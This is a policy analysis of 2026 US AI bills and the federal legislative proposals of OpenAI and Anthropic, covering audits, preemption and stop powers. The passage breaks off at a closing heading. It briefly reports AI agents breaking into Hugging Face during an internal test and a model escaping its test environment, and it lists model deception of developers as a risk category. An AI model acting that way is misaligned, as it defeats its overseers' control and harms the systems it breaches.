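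The AI LEAD Act would cost developers money in damages, legal fees and insurance, and they could not easily pass those costs on to another industry. It is therefore a good test of whether they will support a bill that is expensive for them, but the positions of the five developers and their associations on it are unconfirmed. Their positions on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report AI dangers from retaliation, are also unconfirmed.

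### Permission to share warnings and to wait

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict trade, can discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety. If two developers found that their next models could help someone make a biological weapon and agreed to delay their release for three months, a customer or regulator might sue them for conspiring to limit supply. An article in Just Security argues that uncertainty about such cases deters useful cooperation, while competition leaves each company less time to build safeguards.

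The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914) would create an exemption letting companies share information about serious risks, such as theft of a model by a foreign adversary, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's training, testing or release (U.S. Senate, 2026). Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Banks introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 July 2026, and its House sponsors include Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu.

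Before an agreement to delay began, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. The notice would have to state the risk and the scope of the restriction, but the companies would not have to wait for approval, and the notice would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served any purpose other than addressing the risk. Two developers that delayed a model partly to keep prices high would therefore lose their protection. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

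The July bill goes further than an amendment to the House defence bill that Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered in June. That amendment, published by the House Rules Committee as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected exchanges of information meant to coordinate strategies for delay, whereas the July bill expressly protects agreements to delay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Whether the final package includes any such exemption is unconfirmed.

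Google is the only one of the five developers listed as endorsing the bill in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The other endorsers include the Software & Information Industry Association, the Association for Competitive Technology and several AI safety groups. John Connell, a Google vice president, said the bill gives the industry "clear rules of the road to share threat intelligence". He also welcomed cooperation on standards but did not mention agreements to delay a model, which would affect Google's business far more.

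Other developers have an interest in the bill. The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and that OpenAI and Google have published similar findings. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft endorsed the bill.

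Google would give up nothing by supporting the bill, which requires no company to share a warning or delay a model and would reduce the legal risk for those that choose to. Customers might be worse off if companies used the exemption to delay products for commercial reasons, so the burden of proof matters.

### Who pays, and who endorses

| Bill | Who would bear most of the cost | Developers in favour |
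|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Nvidia and AMD | Microsoft and Anthropic, reportedly |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Chipmakers and their toolmakers | Anthropic; OpenAI privately, according to unnamed sources |
| AI LEAD Act | AI developers | Unconfirmed |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Possibly customers, if companies misuse it | Google |

The complaint that developers' positions serve their own interests holds up well on these bills, since every known endorsement was of a bill text that would place little burden on the endorser. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes a careful version of this complaint in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many developers sincerely hold their views on safety, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend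 huge sums and are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese. Limits on chip exports to China would help protect the two companies from that competition, whatever their motives.

There are counterexamples beyond these bills. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would subject OpenAI itself to audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). In July, when Anthropic's chief executive called for curbs on China's access to chips, he also called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic's own (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

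Developers also don't back every bill that would impose costs only on others. Meta buys many AI chips, and the GAIN AI Act would have given it priority over Chinese buyers, but it took no position on the bill. The 2026 chip limits would have cost OpenAI little directly, but it reportedly stopped pushing for them when doing so could have upset an investor and the president. A company's relations with its suppliers and the White House seem to matter as much as a bill's direct cost.

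The security case for chip limits does not depend on developers' motives. American Compass and Heritage Action, which sell no AI models, pressed House leaders to keep the same three bills. Their support is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it does not show how long a developer would keep making that argument if the limits began to hurt its business. Anthropic has at least given something up by leaving ITI, while OpenAI reportedly gave lawmakers its assurances in private.

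## The bills OpenAI and Anthropic proposed themselves

Most of the bills that developers endorsed on chips and antitrust would have burdened them little. In June 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law that would impose duties on themselves, and by October Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill in Congress. Both June plans would require outside checks on frontier models. They differ most on whether the government should have the power to stop a model, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic supported. Anthropic's later draft bill included that power, but under such strict conditions that the government could seldom use it.

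### The state laws behind the plans

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety and security protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. In 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Large business and technology groups opposed it.

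The endorsement did not commit Anthropic to much new work. In its announcement, Anthropic pointed out that it already released reports on its models' capabilities and limitations, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. The law mainly requires companies like these to continue those practices.

Anthropic has since supported stricter measures. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 summary of its proposals, notes that the company supported several state disclosure laws but argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". The Massachusetts bill that Anthropic backed goes well beyond SB 53 by requiring independent tests. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, another frontier safety measure, by name.

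OpenAI warmed to state laws later. In March 2025 it had asked the federal government to protect participating companies from state rules on frontier security, and the super PAC that its president helped fund chose the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target. By June 2026 OpenAI was treating SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as models for Congress. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint OpenAI released on 2 June, calls this approach "reverse federalism". Under it, states try out rules and settle on similar ones, then Congress adopts those rules nationally and preempts state laws on the same risks.

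Lehane (2026) repeated the argument in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and welcomed the progress in Illinois. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI endorsed SB 53 or the RAISE Act before they passed. Praising a state law after it has passed is easier for a company than backing the bill while other firms are fighting it, especially if the company also asks to replace the law.

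The claim that states agree has some independent support from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which finds an emerging consensus centred on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But states may agree less than OpenAI suggests. Khan (2026), who analysed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the state laws and other measures OpenAI cites do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Someone would have to choose among them, and each choice could make the federal law stricter or looser than a particular state's.

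The two companies reportedly took opposite sides on SB 3444, an Illinois bill about developers' liability, but their exact positions are unconfirmed. Their federal plans differ only slightly on liability. OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for partial ones. Under Anthropic's plan, compliance with federal law would neither protect a developer from state claims nor create a presumption in its favour.

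### OpenAI's blueprint

Under OpenAI's plan, developers would test their models for severe risks, including cyber attacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They would publish their safety frameworks, secure their model weights and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks and the law.

OpenAI also wanted Congress to make the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, permanent, as the codification bills would. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide what to do, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release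 the model without penalty.

If CAISI found that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid and recommended stronger filters, the developer could still release the model the next day without them, as long as it disclosed the finding and explained its decision. CAISI could not block the release, though bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit might deter the developer.

Separate reviews would cover what happens before release. CAISI would certify outside assessors to periodically examine companies' security, their internal use of powerful models and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI thought recursive self-improvement might become the most important safety issue of the coming decade and admitted that nobody could yet measure it reliably.

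OpenAI disagreed slightly with the White House about which agency should evaluate risks. The June executive order gave the job to the NSA, while OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI also proposed banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That rule would hurt rivals that skip evaluations more than OpenAI, which already voluntarily lets CAISI test its models.

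### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The framework would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also passed one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938, but the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups.

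Developers would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. The overall risk report would have to discuss any model used only inside the company if it was much riskier than the models on sale.

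Each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. It could publish criticism without the company's permission but could not reveal trade secrets or national security information. Anthropic recognised that companies might go "evaluator shopping", choosing whoever asked the least of them. Its suggested remedies included government ratings, licensing, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators.

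Anthropic's plan differs most sharply from OpenAI's in giving an agency a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The agency could act if a developer had not completed and published its reports and evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessments showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further covered models until the problem was fixed, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

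Anthropic left open who should have the final say and offered lawmakers several possible safeguards against overreach. One would make the agency sue for any remedy instead of imposing it directly. In an emergency the government might still act first, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another would limit the agency to the four listed violations and forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk.

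Because of this flexibility, the framework supports a stop power only in principle and leaves the hardest decision open. Anthropic was more definite on preemption. It said Congress should not displace state law unless the federal law met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, preemption should cover only the specific safety functions that Congress took over.

### The draft bill of October 2026

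On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* attributes the first account of the lobbying to three people with knowledge of it. Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day, so the evidence for its existence and origin doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

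The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only for a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

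*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case and could not substitute an evaluator's warning for it. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November, mentions the $500 million and $1 billion coverage tests but takes them from the June framework. It is unconfirmed whether the October draft uses the same tests. They are also separate from the $1 billion in damage that would justify a block. A developer could spend far more than $1 billion on research, and so fall under the law, without any of its models meeting the test for a block.

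| Term | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Large frontier developers"; no figures | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Unconfirmed |
| Testing | Developer tests; CAISI also evaluates the most capable models before release | Developer tests for four kinds of risk | Developer tests for serious risks |
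| Publication | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Safety framework, report on each major model, risk report every six months | Safety plans and reports on new models |
| Incident reports | For deployed models; no deadline given | To an agency within 15 days | To Commerce; deadline unconfirmed |
| Auditors and their oversight | Annual audit, plus periodic reviews by CAISI-certified assessors | At least one independent evaluator; licensing, ratings and random assignment as options | Evaluators register with Commerce but certify themselves; developers may pay them |
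| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation and anonymous internal channels | Protection; details unconfirmed |
| Stop power | None | Yes, through an agency or a court | Only a federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Preemption | State laws on the same frontier risks | Only if federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | State laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, among others |
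| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences"; no figures | Fines that rise with repeat violations and global revenue | Unconfirmed |

Small differences in wording could decide whether a duty applies. Under either June plan, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell the government about the best-known AI safety incident of the year, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test. OpenAI's incident rule covers deployed models. Anthropic's framework lists stolen or maliciously altered weights, actual catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, and the break-in might fit none of these.

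An Anthropic spokesperson said the October draft represents the proposals in the June framework. The draft shares the framework's main duties but gives the government less power to stop deployments. The framework would let an agency seek a ban on further deployments by a developer that had skipped its evaluation or denied the evaluator access, even if no one had shown that its models were dangerous. The draft would allow a block only if a catastrophe were imminent. The framework also used California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material." A model that would probably help someone build a biological weapon within three years poses a material risk, but under the draft Commerce would struggle to prove that an attack was imminent.

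The draft also does not meet the framework's own condition for preemption. It would displace state laws without the licensing, ratings or random assignment that Anthropic had suggested for evaluators, and its stop power is much weaker than the strongest version in the framework. Anthropic can argue that it never promised all of these measures, since it presented many of them as options, but it had made the strongest ones a condition of preemption.

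### The export controls of June

Two days after Anthropic published its framework, export controls took two of its models offline. The order of 12 June barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The institute attributes the decision to officials' concern about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos models and calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". It thinks the episode made a federal statute urgent.

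The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access the next day. The company could not offer the public its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and no judge had approved the controls.

Under the October draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of a cyber attack that would do more than $1 billion in damage or seriously hurt more than 50 people. That would have been hard to prove, because no such attack had been attributed to the model. Export controls would presumably remain in force, and government lawyers could argue that a limit on foreign users is not a suspension. Anthropic's lawyers could reply that the limit has the same effect as a suspension, since the June order cut off Americans too.

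Hashim connects the draft to this history, describing Anthropic as a company that was targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and now wants to protect itself. He also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against it than about weak enforcement against everyone. Both infer a motive from the draft's text and timing. Anthropic is not known to have cited the June controls as its reason for wanting judicial review.

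The order could not have prompted Anthropic to propose court enforcement and expedited judicial review, because both were already in its framework of 10 June, before the order. The framework also proposed that no developer should suffer for reasons unrelated to its models' risks or evaluation record. Anthropic may already have had the administration in mind, because the Pentagon had banned it in February. The June controls could still explain why the October draft made a lawsuit the government's only route, when the framework had listed it as one option among others.

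Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to want a court involved. Taking a model off the market can ruin a company, and officials might use that power to reward friends or punish critics. A judge can check for such abuse. But the framework's emergency option, under which the government acts first and a court reviews the decision soon afterwards, could also have protected Anthropic, and it would have been much more useful against a model that was already causing harm.

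### Criticism and the companies' answers

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that, if preemption came first, companies could spend years without working state rules or a working federal system. Congress can preempt state law in a day, but CAISI needs years to develop test methods and certify assessors. SB 53, by contrast, is already in force, with its own penalties.

OpenAI's plan also attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining it, and there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Khan compares the blueprint's incident reporting to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber attacks. Four years after that law passed, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

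She also sees loopholes in the duties that look easy to use. A developer would write its own safety framework and report, then decide what to redact from them. The annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, so it might miss a framework that required too little or a report that left out something important. Khan suggests giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted version. She adds that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

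It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI responded to Khan. The blueprint anticipates part of her criticism by recommending that CAISI get new duties gradually and by calling its proposals guiding principles. It also asks for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean either once the law has passed or once the federal system is working. Only the second reading largely answers the worry about a gap, so a bill would have to specify when preemption starts.

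Anthropic was instead criticized in June for asking for too much. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that its ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its dominance. The revenue and spending tests weaken that accusation, since they exempt small challengers and would cover Anthropic as well as its large rivals.

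By October, safety advocates were complaining that Anthropic was asking for too little. Hashim argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, because it set no standards for evaluators and would make it very hard to block dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The draft forbids payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping four months earlier.

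Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it in use. He also objected that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Hashim complained that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI thought that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

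Anthropic's draft bill sets a high threshold for suspending a model, but developers would have to test and report on their models even if the models did not meet it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft also leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that the government could not regulate a model that threatened only a few people. The article is right, though, that the government could not suspend a model because of AI-powered fraud.

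Some of the critics also liked parts of the draft. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but rated it below the FRONTIER Act. Hashim preferred its security rules to those in the House bill, and liked its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Anthropic conceded quickly, but only after the leak. It is unconfirmed whether the company has since given lawmakers a corrected text. Around the same time, Punchbowl's sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate deal on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators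 Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

### What each company would give up

Much of what OpenAI proposed was already its practice or its legal duty. On 28 May, five days before the blueprint, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety work matched California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It was also voluntarily letting CAISI test models before release. The blueprint would make that testing mandatory and require OpenAI to publish unfavourable findings. Annual audits would go beyond California and New York law, judging by Anthropic's description of independent evaluation as an addition to what those states require.

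These are real burdens, and they would affect a company with a weak model to hide. In return, OpenAI wanted a single national set of rules on frontier risks. This is much closer to a bargain than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, which would have let companies choose whether to take part. But OpenAI kept control over releases, which would probably be the hardest thing for it to give up. It later backed the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to halt dangerous deployments, so it may have changed its position on this.

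Anthropic's June framework offered more, going beyond California and New York law with regular risk reports, independent evaluators and a government power to block models. Anthropic already worked with outside evaluators by late 2026, so having to use one would have changed little. It conceded more by accepting that a failed or missing evaluation could stop it from releasing new models. The October draft largely dropped that concession but included the preemption that Anthropic had reserved for a strong law in the framework.

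On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that went further still. It would require risk assessments before a company trained advanced models or used them internally, and compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could block training as well as deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up. Amodei also wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and to let companies be sued even if they followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

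One of Amodei's proposed rules would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, much longer than the 14-day wait Anthropic planned to try. Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which suggests that it would accept some delay without a law. Some safety experts still thought Amodei's outline would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban on superintelligence.

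By accepting a federal floor, Amodei gave up the benefit Anthropic had sought in October. This was a clear move towards stricter rules, but Anthropic had less to lose by then, because the Democrats' election victory and Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act had made broad preemption less likely whatever Anthropic said. An outline also commits a company to less than a draft bill does, because it leaves the definitions for later, and these were the weakest part of Anthropic's October text.

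It is unconfirmed whether Google, Meta or Microsoft has published a federal plan as specific as these. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) judges Amodei's outline more detailed than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but does not compare it with Meta's position. In 2023, Microsoft supported licensing of advanced models, which would have been a substantial duty. When Google requested preemption in March 2025, it named no duty that it would accept in return. Anthropic was caught falling short of its own published terms in October, a risk that companies avoid if they publish none.

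## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026, two days after OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and six days before Anthropic's framework for one. In July, the draft's rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). OpenAI has backed the bill's outside audits but has not endorsed the bill as a whole. The other four developers' positions on the bill are unconfirmed.

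### From one draft to eleven bills

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to preempt state AI laws. Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight of AI, agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April. In the draft they wrote together, Obernolte accepted federal duties for developers in exchange for preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the result a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Neither author appeared to have the backing of party leaders, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

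The draft's 45 sections covered much more than frontier safety, ranging from AI lessons in schools to penalties for AI-assisted fraud. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces several of them to earlier bipartisan bills, including the Cantwell-Young bill on CAISI. The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, given it regulatory powers and authorised $100 million a year for three years, five times the yearly amount in H.R. 9363, the House bill to codify CAISI.

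The main duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as examples. Covered companies would have had to publish safety frameworks, disclose the risks they had assessed before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

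Filed as one bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors instead divided it into 11 bills, Saxena reports, and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena writes in one place that all 11 cleared the Science Committee, and in another that only the bills assigned to that committee did. The frontier safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. Dividing the draft let members approve popular parts, such as research funding, without first settling the argument over state laws, and let companies praise those parts without taking a position on audits.

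### Three sizes of developer

As printed the day before its introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. It places more duties on larger developers.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Report on each new model; incident reports |
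| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; reports on internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The revenue test counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, so Google, Meta and Microsoft would meet it through their other businesses alone. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

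A developer would have to publish the report on a new model, often called a model card, no later than the model's release. The report would describe the model's intended uses, the tests for catastrophic risk and their results, and any role outsiders played in the testing. The developer could redact trade secrets or security details but would have to send the government an unredacted copy. When Khan criticised OpenAI's blueprint, she had wanted a regulator to get such a copy.

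Large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect model weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, a step California's SB 53 lacks. Bullock complains that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, meets the state law's requirements by publishing a sparse, general document.

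A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the deadline in the June draft as 15 days. A developer would have 24 hours to notify law enforcement of an incident that threatened imminent death or serious injury.

The list of incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt, and a report must state whether internal use was involved. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, though its own blueprint might not have required it to. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company could still dispute whether an incident qualifies. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that week as the kind of event that "shouldn't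 stay behind closed doors".

Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations of these rules. The US attorney general could sue to collect the penalties. States would lose the power to write many of their own rules, but any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could also sue.

### Two kinds of audit

The bill provides for two kinds of audit. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation, a body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

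Suppose a company promised in its framework to test once a year whether its models would help with biological weapons. The annual auditor would confirm that the company had run the test. The licensed verifier could conclude that one test a year was too few and recommend more.

Verifiers would apply the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyber attack or a model's escape from control. The bill gives no method for weighing benefits such as new medicines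 against a small chance of mass death, so each verifier would have to propose one when it applied for a licence.

A verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to give its opinion of that response. The company would also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

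Bullock notes that the June draft let CAISI fine a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this weakness. It requires Commerce to write rules on when a company must take corrective action, and it lets the department order extra assessments. But the bill itself penalises a company for failing to respond to a recommendation, not for rejecting it. If Commerce wrote weak rules, a company could explain every six months why it disagreed with its verifier without being fined.

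Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which could reward leniency. But Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put warnings in writing. They would also have broad immunity from lawsuits, so a family harmed by a badly assessed model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

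### The power to suspend a model

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The main published accounts of the June draft do not mention this power, so the sponsors seem to have added it in July.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and, in urgent cases, issued without warning the company. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

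Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge considered whether it had good reason. In June 2026, export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public for less than half that time. Anthropic's October draft would have required the government to persuade a judge before keeping a model off the market.

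The word "imminent" is also less restrictive in the FRONTIER Act than in Anthropic's draft. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so on a literal reading the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would argue that Congress meant something more urgent, and a court might agree.

In return, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue to block an order issued outside this process. This protection would address part of the complaint about the June export controls. But officials could try to get around the limit by giving another reason for an order, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

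### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said these included a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks for AI content. The office also said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Bullock expected courts to go further. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which states could not do. By the same reasoning, a court might strike down a state rule on chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. He thought the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, and possibly many child-safety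 laws.

The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children from AI systems and set rules for their own purchases. This narrower ban would probably spare the Texas law and much of what worried Bullock.

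| Term | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed outside audits | Companies earning over $500 million a year | Very large developers only |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Main regulator | CAISI, outside NIST | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Stop power | None in the main published accounts | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
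| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting breaches of federal law | No section on retaliation |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

For a developer, the July bill offers a smaller benefit that lasts longer. The bill is also broader than it looks because its ban on state rules covers AI developers of every size, including those too small to have any federal duty. The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents" and is not clearly limited to catastrophes. The bill might therefore displace a state law requiring developers of medical chatbots to report dangerous advice, although no federal rule would require the same report.

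### What the companies and associations said

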